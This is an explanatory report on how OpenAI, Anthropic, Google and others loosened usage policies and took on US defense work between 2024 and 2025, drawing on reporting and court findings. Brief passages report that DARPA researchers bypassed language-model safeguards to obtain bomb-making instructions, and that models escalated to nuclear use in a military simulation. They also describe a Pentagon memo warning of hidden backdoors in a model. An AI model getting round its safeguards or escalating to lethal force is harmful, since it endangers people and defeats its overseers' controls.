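# Frontier AI developers' shift to defense and military work, 2024–2025

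## Usage policies, defense customers and the labs' position before 2024

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Five American ones matter for the turn to defense work: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which makes the Llama models; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Through 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had written rules that limited military use in some way. Between January 2024 and July 2025 all four loosened or dropped them, and by the end of that period OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had contracts with the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon. (The Trump administration calls it the Department of War.)

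The labs' reasons for shifting to defense work are disputed. One possibility is that they wanted national-security status partly to escape the AI, liability and transparency laws that apply to ordinary commercial products. Judging this requires knowing what limits their old usage policies set and how far those limits had ever bound anyone.

### What a usage policy is

A usage policy is a developer's set of rules for what customers may do with its models. Many companies call it an acceptable use policy. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected 30 developers' policies as of April 2024 and sorted their prohibitions into 127 categories. Disinformation and harassment were prohibited most often, in 26 policies each. Only seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Google was not among them because it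 kept its limits on weapons in a separate statement of principles.

A developer has three ways to enforce such rules. The most basic is a contract, which gives the developer grounds to act if a customer breaks them. Anthropic described its *Terms of Service* (2023) as a "legally binding agreement", and anyone who used Claude under those terms also acknowledged having read the usage policy. Meta's Llama 2 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run them on their own machines without opening an account. Meta therefore wrote the usage policy into the licence that comes with the download.

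A lab that runs a model on its own servers can detect violations by inspecting what customers send to it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) mention both automated and manual checks, with suspension or termination for repeated or serious violations. Anthropic has a Safeguards Team for this work, and its current *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn customers or to slow or cut off their service. Meta has few ways of seeing how Llama is used once someone runs it on private hardware. Klyman adds that it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, which puts the licence in some doubt.

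The last layer is the model's own behavior. Developers train models to refuse requests that would break the policy, and some add filters that screen the output. A model may therefore refuse to help with a use that the customer's contract permits. Military buyers evidently care about this. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) drew on documents, obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit, that show the Pentagon asking OpenAI for a version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates".

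None of these measures works especially well. Users can bypass a model's refusals with adversarial prompts or remove them with further training. Cloud companies that resell a lab's models have their own policies, and Klyman found little evidence that they used the available tools to enforce the lab's policies. Most developers publish very little about enforcement. Google had disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative-AI policy.

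A usage policy constrains the customer but does very little to constrain the company that wrote it, and this limit matters more for what happened after 2023. Developers draft these policies without outside input, as Klyman points out, and they can redraft them the same way. OpenAI warned in its February 2023 text that its policies "may change", and its current *Usage Policies* include the line "We update as we learn." Anthropic makes a similar reservation.

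A lab can also keep its public policy unchanged and negotiate different terms with particular customers. Anthropic now reserves the right to tailor its restrictions, by contract, to the mission and legal authority of certain government customers. Klyman raised the possibility of similar arrangements for weapons manufacturers and noted that such terms are generally not public. A published policy is therefore good evidence of what a lab told its ordinary customers on a given date, but weaker evidence of what it would have accepted from the Pentagon.

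### Three things "national-security status" can mean

The phrase covers arrangements with different consequences. In the simplest, a defense or intelligence agency is a customer, as when an army office buys access to a chatbot much as a bank would. OpenAI entered this kind of arrangement in February 2026, when it decided to offer ChatGPT to the US military through Genai.mil, a Pentagon program that gives its personnel AI tools. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that the company deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept it.

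For classified work, the model runs on a classified network, which holds secret government information and has no connection to the public internet. OpenAI announced an agreement for this later the same month in *Our agreement with the Department of War*, where it criticized other labs for relying mainly on usage policies as their safeguard in national-security deployments. That criticism is at least consistent with how weak those policies are in the civilian market.

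A legal exemption depends on the text of a statute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes.

A lab can have defense customers without doing classified work, as when an army office uses its chatbot to draft leave forms. It can also do classified work without gaining a legal exemption, since it can run a model on a classified network and still sell its consumer chatbot under the same consumer law as before. The claim that the labs "sought national-security status" could therefore be clearly true if it means seeking defense customers, true of only some labs if it means doing classified work, and still unproven if it means seeking legal exemption.

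### Project Maven

Google set limits on its military work because of a staff revolt in 2018. The year before, the Pentagon had started Project Maven, its first major attempt to get technology companies to help it deploy AI. The military wanted machine-learning software that could pick out objects in the vast store of imagery from its 1,100 drones, so that analysts could better target strikes against the Islamic State. Google won a contract for this in September 2017. According to The Intercept (2018), the company tried to conceal its role by working through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor.

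The Intercept and Gizmodo exposed the arrangement in March 2018. eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* reported Google's defense that the work was meant to save lives and that the models used only unclassified data. Many employees objected in a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, describing Maven as a "customized AI surveillance engine". They asked Google to end the contract and, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven*, to adopt a clear policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". About 4,000 people signed the letter, more than 700 academics wrote in support, and about a dozen employees resigned.

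After staff protests, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told employees on June 1, 2018 that the company would let the 18-month contract lapse in March 2019. "There will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Executives had played down the deal as worth only $9 million, but The Intercept found that Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

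The Maven decision conceded less than the signatories wanted. Google did not promise to stay out of other military AI contracts, and Greene's division was then pursuing a much larger one, the Pentagon's JEDI cloud-computing contract. Google then went further by adopting AI principles in which, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), it pledged not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) discussed the Maven decision as part of the wider debate over autonomous weapons. By October, Google had also dropped its bid for JEDI, worth up to $10 billion, saying it would be inconsistent with its AI principles.

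Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, defended working with the military that same month. Some Microsoft employees had published a letter urging the company not to bid for JEDI, but its president, Brad Smith, replied that it had already bid. Axios' *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military* (2018) reported that Smith gave patriotic reasons and also argued that a company that withdrew from the market would lose its say in how armed forces use the technology. Staff who objected could ask to transfer to other work. Amazon's Jeff Bezos told a conference in San Francisco, "We are going to continue to support the DoD," SpaceWar reported. He added that the country would be in trouble if big technology companies turned their backs on the department.

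Smith's argument about influence is hard to test, but Project Maven continued after Google left. The data-analytics company Palantir took over the contract, and Microsoft and Amazon later did Maven work as well. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, compared 2018 with the aftermath of a new Google contract with the Pentagon and judged that Google's employees now had limited leverage.

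### Why the Pentagon went to private suppliers

When a supplier objected, the Pentagon could not simply build the technology itself. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) traces this to decisions made long before AI. During the Second World War, government planners dictated the terms of weapons production, including prices and the allocation of scarce materials. From the end of the 1970s, the government increasingly outsourced technology development because it expected commercial competition to be faster and cheaper. In the process, it gave up its own capacity to produce weapons, maintain systems and manage purchases. After the Cold War, the defense industry shrank to a handful of dominant firms.

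The Pentagon mostly rents access to AI, which gives it limited control over the models it depends on. Toh and Mullins argue for rebuilding its in-house capacity, while a defender of outsourcing would put more emphasis on what commercial firms do well. Either way, a military that wanted a frontier model had few sellers to choose from, so their usage policies mattered to it.

At the end of 2023 the Pentagon was interested in AI but not yet rushing to adopt it. In a speech that November, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks called AI a key part of the department's approach to innovation, but cautioned that most current offerings were not technically mature enough to meet its ethical principles.

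### Where the four labs stood at the end of 2023

Before 2024, OpenAI and Meta explicitly prohibited military use. OpenAI's prohibition stood until January 10, 2024, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), and Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* contained a similar one. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy*, which took effect on September 15, 2023, prohibited particular activities regardless of the customer and had no separate entry for the military.

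| Lab | What its rules ruled out | General ban on military use? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weapons development; "military and warfare" | Yes, on a plain reading | The Intercept |
| Anthropic | Designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons; "battlefield management applications"; covert tracking of people | No | Anthropic |
| Meta (Llama 2) | Military, warfare and espionage uses; work under US arms-export rules; weapon development | Yes, on a plain reading | Meta |
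| Google | Developing weapons, certain surveillance systems and technology that undermines human rights | No | EPIC |

Google's entry was a pledge about what the company itself would develop, whereas the other three companies' policies restricted what customers could do. Klyman lists xAI's Grok-1 among the models that came without a usage policy.

The OpenAI and Meta bans may not have covered every military use. Both companies listed military use under a heading about activities that risk physical harm. The Intercept took OpenAI's wording to exclude any official use by a military, but one could argue that an army clerk summarizing procurement forms puts nobody in danger and so falls outside the ban.

 

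OpenAI never settled the point publicly. *Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?* (The Intercept, May 2023) reports that the company would not answer questions about a military intelligence agency's use of ChatGPT or say whether it intended to enforce its ban. Meta's ban was at least as broad, but it applied to a model that Meta could not monitor or switch off.

There was also a way around OpenAI's rules through Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, resold its software and was itself a major defense contractor. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relays a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon was experimenting with OpenAI's models through Microsoft as far back as 2023. If the sources are right, these experiments began while OpenAI's published rules still prohibited military use.

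## January 2024: OpenAI removes its ban on military use

OpenAI removed the ban on January 10, 2024, when it rewrote its whole usage policy. It did not announce the change, and in its changelog it described the update only as making the policies clearer and adding "more service-specific guidance". The Intercept noticed that the words "military and warfare" were gone from the policy page and reported it the same week.

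### The old and new texts

Until then, the policy had been mainly a list of disallowed uses, with the military ban under the entry on physical harm. The list had a separate entry for "high risk government decision-making". The rewrite replaced the list with general principles for all users, illustrated with examples, and added rules for developers who build on OpenAI's models and people who make custom chatbots for its GPT Store.

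| Subject | Until January 10, 2024 | From January 10, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Military use | "Military and warfare" ruled out by name | No mention |
| Weapons | No "weapons development" | No using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Harm to people | No activity with a high risk of physical harm | No using the service to harm yourself or others |
| Property and computer systems | No generating malware | No destroying property or breaching the security of a service or system |
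| Form | List of disallowed uses | Universal principles with examples, then rules for particular services |

Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, logged the change for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services. Bai described the universal rules as the existing restrictions, reworded and with more examples. That description fits the weapons rule, which OpenAI expanded to cover using weapons as well as developing them. But the new text has no counterpart to the military entry, and neither Bai nor OpenAI's changelog mentioned its removal.

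The tone of the policy also changed. The Independent highlighted a new statement that users should have "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit". The old policy, at least on a plain reading, ruled out any military activity, whereas the new one let an army do what any other customer could, provided it did not use the service to hurt people or to make or use weapons.

### Three military tasks under each text

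An army intelligence officer might ask ChatGPT for a one-page summary of a stack of field reports. The old policy ruled this out on a plain reading, though the officer could have argued that summarizing puts nobody in danger. The new policy seems to allow it. The example is realistic, since The Intercept noted that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which directly supports US combat operations, had openly speculated about using ChatGPT to help its analysts. Intercepted phone calls would be a harder case, because OpenAI told The Washington Times (2024) that its policy also ruled out "communications surveillance".

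Writing code for an army logistics system is easier to judge because, on a plain reading, the old ban covered it as military work and nothing in the new principles prohibits it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that the new wording left room for OpenAI to support military infrastructure as long as the work was not weapons development in a narrow sense. Software that routes spare parts to a motor pool is plainly acceptable, but the same software might route artillery shells to a gun battery, and the policy gives no test for when supplying a weapon becomes part of using it.

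The old policy barred using the models to choose targets, both as warfare and as high-risk government decision-making. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), published the same month as the rewrite, gave good reasons for caution. It put five language models, including two versions of GPT-4, in charge of simulated countries. All five showed sudden escalations that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they chose to use nuclear weapons. These were strategic decisions in a game, so they are only indirect evidence about targeting.

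The new text also appears to forbid target selection, since the purpose of selecting targets is to use weapons and injure people. But a model could rank possible targets and leave the decision to an officer. A Pentagon lawyer could call the ranking a kind of intelligence summary and say that the officer, not the model, uses the weapon. That argument would have failed while the policy still contained the word "warfare".

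### OpenAI's explanation

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply, because everyday users could now build their own chatbots. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. But the military could not use OpenAI's technology to develop or use weapons, injure others, destroy property or break into computer systems.

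In a later email, Felix said more specifically that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national-security work, including cybersecurity tools with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm. The company told The Washington Times that these tools would help secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. It said "it was not clear" whether the old rule on military use would have allowed such work.

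Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, gave more detail about the change at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 16. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), OpenAI was working with DARPA on its AI Cyber Challenge, which the agency had announced in 2023, and had held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. In remarks quoted by Futurism, Makanju called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and said many people thought it would rule out uses like these.

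OpenAI described its old rule both as a blanket prohibition and as a rule whose application "was not clear". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, but under either one, OpenAI wanted to work with the Pentagon and changed rules that prevented it from doing so, or seemed to. The Washington Times reported the change in similar terms. OpenAI itself cited both clarity and a wish for defense customers, so there is no need to choose between them as the motive.

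OpenAI's explanation covers only part of the change it made. An exception for defensive cybersecurity would have removed the doubt about DARPA, and another could have covered veterans' health. Deleting the whole entry also lifted the ban on logistics, intelligence analysis and most of an army's office work. One reasonable defense is that a rule based on harm treats like cases alike. If a civilian hospital may use ChatGPT to schedule its nurses, it is hard to see why a military hospital should not. But that defense supports admitting military customers in general, and OpenAI mostly talked about cybersecurity and veterans.

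### Whether principles are harder to enforce

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser at the Federal Trade Commission, told The Intercept that the remaining language was vague and raised questions about how OpenAI would enforce it. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits who had written with OpenAI researchers in 2022 about the risks of military use, thought the new policy put flexibility and compliance with the law ahead of safety, and noted that both weapons development and warfare can be lawful. This criticism is right about warfare but goes too far on weapons development, which OpenAI still prohibited.

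Felix replied that a principle such as "Don't harm others" is "broad yet easily grasped", and that OpenAI had cited weapons and injury as clear examples. Klyman gives some independent support for broad rules. He observes that catch-all prohibitions make a policy more comprehensive because they cover risks that nobody thought to list. He also notes that they make the policy more malleable, which is close to what worried the critics.

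The old ban was specific, but OpenAI would not promise to enforce it, so it was not obviously better than a vague rule. It was, however, easier for outsiders to check. If a newspaper learned that an army unit was using ChatGPT for its official work, that alone was evidence of a breach. Under the new rule against harm, the newspaper must also find out what the unit did with the output, and armed forces keep much of that secret. The change therefore left more of the job of spotting violations to OpenAI and its customer.

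The model's refusals were not a reliable safeguard either. Alvaro Velasquez, a DARPA program manager, said in October 2023 that researchers working under one of his programs had completely bypassed the safety measures of language models. They got ChatGPT to explain how to make a bomb.

### A former NSA director joins the board

On June 13, 2024, Paul Nakasone, a retired army general, joined OpenAI's board. Nakasone had led the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and US Cyber Command, which conducts the military's operations in cyberspace. He also joined the board's Safety and Security Committee, which advises on critical safety and security decisions.

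OpenAI (2024) justified Nakasone's appointment by the need to protect its supercomputers, customer data and trained model parameters. It also hoped he would help it use AI to defend hospitals, schools and banks against cyberattacks. Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, wrote, "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products," and added that there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board (Roytburg, 2024).

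The appointment by itself is weak evidence for either view. A former head of an intelligence service could help a company protect its models from theft by foreign intelligence services, but such a director would also know the defense agencies well, which would be useful to a company hoping to sell to them. OpenAI's announcement did not mention military sales.

### The October statement on national security

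OpenAI was more direct in a statement on October 24, the day the White House released a National Security Memorandum on AI. OpenAI (2024) listed its existing government work: cyber defense with DARPA, bioscience research with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the US Agency for International Development's use of ChatGPT to reduce paperwork. The company suggested that its technology could also improve logistics, speed up translation and summarization, and help the government study and reduce civilian harm.

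This largely settled the easier cases under the January policy. OpenAI now gave logistics and summarization as examples of suitable national-security work, subject to review. Its Product Policy and National Security teams would assess each proposal against the usage policy, democratic values, safety, responsibility and accountability. OpenAI had developed this framework over the previous several months, after removing the ban in January. By October, an internal process had replaced a rule that outsiders could read and apply.

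The statement, issued six weeks before OpenAI announced a partnership with a weapons maker, repeated that nobody could use the company's technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons.

### Anduril and the ban on weapons

Anduril Industries builds military hardware and a software platform called Lattice. On December 4, 2024, Anduril and OpenAI announced that they would combine their products for "national security missions", beginning with defenses against drones. According to the press release, carried in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), they aimed to improve these systems' ability to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". The companies planned to train models on Anduril's data about drone threats and to explore how the models could process urgent information and reduce human operators' workload.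 Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called the partnership OpenAI's most significant push yet into the defense sector.

Whether this is compatible with a ban on developing weapons depends largely on what "respond" involves. If the model only alerts an operator that an object on the radar is probably a hostile drone, its role is close to air traffic control. The target is also usually a machine, and destroying it may save the soldiers beneath it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the deal as protecting American military personnel.

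Three details count against this simple reading. The January policy banned destroying property, which would include drones, as well as injuring people. Its ban on using weapons had no exception for defensive ones. The press release gave counter-drone systems as the focus of the partnership, but it also listed "legacy manned platforms", which carry people, among the aerial threats to US forces.

The Army's terminology supports this reading. *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities* (Ames, 2025) reported that Anduril had won a competition, run from the Army's office for missiles and space, to supply "fire control" against drones. Fire control is the part of a weapon system that works out where and when to shoot. The report is evidence of how the Army classifies such systems, but it does not establish that OpenAI's models perform fire control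 for Anduril.

Suchman had raised this problem in January, saying it would be disingenuous to contribute to a warfighting platform while claiming no part in developing or using weapons, because the weapon belongs to a larger system that includes command and control. By that reasoning, improving detection improves the weapon. Her argument can be taken too far, since weather forecasts also make artillery more accurate, but software trained on threat data for a system that shoots down aircraft is arguably close to the weapon. The partnership fits the ban only if "weapon" means the thing that strikes and excludes the sensors and software that guide the strike. OpenAI's published rule did not define the term.

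### What the policy says now

OpenAI's current usage policy took effect on November 20, 2026, after its 2025 Pentagon contract and its February 2026 classified agreement. Its wording on weapons is stricter than that of either of the earlier texts. It prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). The October 2025 version already had the same clause.

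There is still no general ban on military use. Customers need OpenAI's review and approval to use the services for national-security, law-enforcement or intelligence purposes, and they may not automate high-stakes actions in those areas without human review. Another clause lets OpenAI exempt particular partners from some of its restrictions, case by case, for an approved use and on conditions that it may put in writing. National-security work is one of the examples in that clause.

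The limits on those approvals come from a document OpenAI released in July 2026. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) describes it as the product of a cross-company effort, with outside help from David Kris, a national-security expert, and applies it to existing work with the Pentagon. The principles rule out support for mass domestic surveillance, for evading the law or oversight, and for high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, made without "appropriate human judgment and accountability".

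OpenAI states that uses related to targeting are "not categorically disallowed", although systems that automate much of the process require heightened scrutiny. Human judgment does not have to involve a human decision on every action, but people must make informed decisions about the conditions of use, such as the type of target, the area and the length of time. OpenAI also declines to draw a fixed line between offensive and defensive operations, arguing that the same capability can serve either purpose. That argument is sensible, but it means that the defensive purpose of the Anduril deal no longer marks a limit on what the company will consider.

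On a plain reading, OpenAI's pre-2024 policy prohibited an army from using its models to summarize intelligence, write logistics code or select targets. The January 2024 policy did not prohibit the first two uses and seemed to forbid the third. An army now needs OpenAI's approval for each of the three, and could in principle get it for all of them. The clause on weapons grew longer over the same period, so anyone who compared only the weapons clauses would conclude that OpenAI had become more restrictive.

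Enforcement also works differently for the Pentagon. In a letter to Amnesty International in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its agreement with the department combined contract terms, technical limits on the model and oversight by embedded staff. If OpenAI found a breach, it would work with the department "to remediate" it, whereas ordinary customers who break the rules may lose access. The embedded staff could make this system better than a published rule that OpenAI would not promise to enforce, but it gives outsiders little to check. Under OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), existing agreements continue to apply, including any express permissions that the public policy would not give.

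## 2024: Anthropic makes exceptions for governments and enters classified networks through Palantir and AWS

Anthropic had no general ban on military use, so an army clerk could already use Claude to summarize procurement forms. But Anthropic prohibited some of the regular work of intelligence agencies, such as tracking people without their consent. In mid-2024 the company began writing exceptions for selected government agencies, while keeping the prohibitions for everyone else.

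### The exceptions of mid-2024

One sentence in the usage policy that took effect on June 6, 2024 allowed Anthropic to sign contracts that adapted its restrictions to certain government customers' "public mission and legal authorities", provided Anthropic judged the contract's limits and safeguards adequate. Every other user remained under the full policy, which prohibited producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing weapons. It also prohibited tracking a person's location or communications without consent, and gave facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications" as examples. Police forces could use Claude for official purposes only to do back-office work and look for missing persons.

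Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, a post from the same summer, described how the company had used this power. It had made Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet available through Amazon Web Services (AWS), in its marketplace for US intelligence agencies and its separate cloud for government work. Selected agencies could now use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military activities early enough for diplomacy to prevent them.

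The rest of the general policy still applied to these agencies. Anthropic specifically mentioned its bans on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. An analyst could therefore ask Claude to search foreign reports for signs of an invasion, but not to help design missiles.

The post was slightly broader on weapons than the policy it summarized. The 2023 policy had prohibited using weapons, but the June 2024 weapons clause did not mention use. The difference was probably small, because another clause prohibited facilitating "any act of violence", but a lawyer negotiating an exception would notice it.

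The exceptions were also limited to models at AI Safety Level 2 under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to how dangerous its capabilities are. *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes terms excluding systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" or show "low-level autonomous capabilities". Domestic surveillance was among the uses that remained forbidden.

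### How an exception differs from deleting a ban

OpenAI deleted its military ban for every customer in January 2024, whereas Anthropic's exceptions applied only to agencies that it had chosen and that had agreed to a contract. According to the terms quoted in the forum post, one factor in the choice was "the extent of the agency's willingness to engage in ongoing dialogue". Anthropic could turn an agency down, or give an intelligence service permissions that it withheld from a police force.

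This gave Anthropic more control but made changes harder for outsiders to notice. The Intercept caught OpenAI's deletion within days because anyone could compare the old page with the new one. Outsiders can't compare versions of a private contract, and Anthropic's permissions did grow. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 2026), the terms that applied to the Pentagon's work in January 2026 permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, certain kinds of intelligence collection, and offensive cyber operations.

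In a 2024 post, Anthropic said that "malicious cyber operations" remained off limits to its government customers. It could argue that an operation ordered by a lawful military command is offensive but not malicious. That reading is defensible, but few people who read the post would have guessed it.

According to the court, the Pentagon's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. In negotiations that began in fall 2025, Anthropic was willing to give up most of the other limits, but its refusal to drop these two led to its dispute with the Pentagon.

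### What each company supplied

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced a partnership with AWS to give US intelligence and defense agencies access to the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. Claude had become available on Palantir's platform earlier that month. Palantir had taken over Project Maven after Google left.

Anthropic supplied the model, Claude. Palantir added it to its AI Platform, software that lets an organization apply AI models to its own data and procedures. AWS supplied the cloud infrastructure and Amazon SageMaker, a managed service for running the model. An agency analyst would therefore work in Palantir's software, which would send a request to a copy of Claude running in the same secure environment and return the answer. The request would not have to reach Anthropic's servers.

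The companies said this would help agencies process large amounts of data, spot patterns, review documents and make decisions faster when time was short, while leaving the decisions to officials. As evidence that the combination worked, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, cited an American insurer that had used 78 AI agents built on Palantir's platform and Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. Underwriting is reasonably comparable to reviewing documents, but the insurer's result is weak evidence of how well Claude would judge an enemy's intentions.

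The classified part of the arrangement depended on Palantir's accreditation at Impact Level 6 (IL6). The Defense Information Systems Agency, which manages much of the Pentagon's information technology, grants this accreditation to cloud environments that can protect information up to the Secret level, one step below Top Secret. An agency can have a model read Secret documents in an accredited environment, which it could not lawfully do with a public chatbot.

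Accreditation applies to the environment in which the model runs, so a lab can use a partner's accredited environment while it takes the time to obtain its own. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 Claude received authorization at Impact Levels 4 and 5, but those levels cover only unclassified information, including the sensitive kind that the government controls. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) described an advantage for firms that had already mastered the public sector's contracting requirements. Palantir was one of those firms in 2024, but Anthropic was not.

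Working through a partner also changed who agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Ordinary customers accept the policy directly, but here a supplier agreed to restrictions that soldiers and analysts were supposed to follow. The district court describes the usage policy for the Pentagon's work as one that platform partners accepted, and the Pentagon referred to terms in its prime contractor's agreement with Anthropic.

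The partnership gave Anthropic defense customers and brought its model into classified work, but Anthropic did not ask for relief from civilian rules in either the press release or the earlier post on government access.

### Claude Gov

By March 2025 the Pentagon was using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic had built for national-security customers. These models also reached the Pentagon through partners' platforms. Anthropic announced them in June in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), saying that agencies at the highest level of US national security were already using them and that only people working in classified environments had access.

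According to the announcement, Claude Gov understood intelligence and defense documents and complex cybersecurity data better than the public models, was more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and refused less often when dealing with classified information. Anthropic suggested using the models for strategic planning, operational support, intelligence analysis and threat assessment, and said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models.

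The refusals changed because a public model may decline to work with documents marked secret. That is sensible if someone has leaked the document, but it makes the model useless to a cleared analyst who handles such documents all day. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who leads Anthropic's public-sector business, said in a press release quoted in Nextgov's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) that the company had drawn on customers' feedback and operational needs.

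Without such changes, a model's trained refusals can get in the way of a legitimate government user. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its prompts. The government later cited the episode against Anthropic, but it is weak evidence of bad faith. The district court found that Anthropic worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and that nothing in the record suggested the agency was dissatisfied with the result.

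Refusals are also the only part of a usage policy built into the model itself. If Anthropic trains a model to refuse less, more decisions about its use depend on the customer's judgment rather than Anthropic's. The public description of Claude Gov mentions fewer refusals only for classified material, which leaves unclear whether the model would refuse, for example, to compile a list of American protesters.

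### What Anthropic can see, change or switch off

The fullest account of how Claude runs on the Pentagon's systems comes from the lawsuits over the department's decision to exclude Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The district court found that Anthropic's role consists of providing the model to the department or its main contractor. After that, the company cannot view the department's prompts or access, alter or shut down the model.

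A deployed Claude model does not learn from the documents it reads or drift on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. Changing its behavior requires replacing it with a newly trained model. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new model with prompts that imitate real tasks before approving it. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

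| Means of control | Public Claude | Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The user agrees to it | Partners agree to a version with fewer restrictions |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene | Claude Gov records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Cutting off a user | Anthropic can slow, suspend or end access | Anthropic has no technical means |
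| Changing the model | Anthropic can release a new version | Anthropic can supply a new version, but the Pentagon decides whether to deploy it |
| Trained refusals | Part of the model | Part of the model, with fewer refusals on classified material |

The court called the usage policy for this work "a purely contractual limit". If an agency breached the policy by using Claude to analyze the movements of thousands of Americans on the public service, Anthropic's monitoring might flag it and the company could close the account. But the risk scores would stay with the customer on a classified network, and Anthropic would find out only if someone at the agency, its contractor or a newspaper revealed the breach. Anthropic could then complain, go to court or decline to supply the next model, but the existing copy would keep running until someone else turned it off.

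Meta is in a similar position when somebody downloads Llama, although Anthropic at least knows who its customer is and has a contract it can invoke. The staff embedded under OpenAI's 2026 agreement could in principle notice things that a distant supplier would miss. Anthropic also has employees with Top Secret clearances, but a clearance only lets them see secrets connected with particular work, not inspect whatever a customer does.

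These facts deserve some caution because they come largely from a declaration by Ramasamy, an Anthropic executive with an interest in the outcome. But the Pentagon, which knows how its own networks are set up, offered no evidence to contradict him, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing. His account of access after deployment is therefore about as reliable as an outsider could expect.

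In a memorandum of March 2, 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during military operations, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The district court found nothing in the record that described how Anthropic could disable or alter the model from outside. By that summer, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic kept access to deployed models.

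The department's remaining argument was that Anthropic could secretly change a model's behavior before delivering it, to suit the company's own moral and policy judgments. This is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that it can influence a model before deployment, and no set of test prompts can cover everything a model might do. But the same worry applies to other suppliers. The district court observed that many defense technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into their systems, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

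The court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, but a month later the company lost a parallel case under a different statute. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court voted 2–1 on September 25 to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to integrate Claude into its systems posed a risk covered by that statute. The August order therefore doesn't settle whether Anthropic is a risk, but its findings remain the best available evidence on whether Anthropic can access a model that is already running.

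### What is known about operational use

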